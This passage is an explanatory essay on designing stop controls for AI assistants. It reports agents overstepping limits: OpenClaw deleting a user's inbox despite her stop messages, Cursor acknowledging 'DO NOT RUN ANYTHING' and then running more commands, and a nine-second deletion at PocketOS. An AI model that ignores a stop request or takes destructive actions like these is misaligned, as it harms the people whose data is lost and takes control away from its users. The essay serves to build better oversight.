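Yue had already noticed the departure and mainly needed a way to stop it, but messages from her phone didn't work. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* reports that readers later told her OpenClaw has a built-in command for this, which is to send only the word "stop". If they were right, the control existed but she didn't know how to use it. A user in a panic is likely to type a whole sentence, so a large button would be better than a special word.

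A request to stop is unreliable if it depends on the model to comply. Crane describes a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. A reliable control would act on the harness, which would refuse to carry out the model's next action. It would also need to stop any subagents and scheduled tasks.

As a fallback, the user could cut off the assistant's access at the mail service or the bank. This works from any phone, even if the computer running the assistant doesn't respond. But it wouldn't stop the assistant from using information it had already copied, as Vo discovered.

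Having a stop control within reach can save substantial time. If an assistant deletes five messages a second, a user who needs a minute to get to the computer will lose 300 more. But no person could have stopped the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, and stopping an assistant doesn't undo what it has already done. It can also leave a job half done, for example with a flight booked but no hotel. The control should therefore show the last completed action and let the user continue from there.

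A stop control barely reduces the assistant's usefulness while nobody presses it, and users can test it before they need it. They could start the assistant on a long, harmless task such as labelling old newsletters, leave the house, press stop on their phone, and later count how many messages it labelled after they pressed stop.
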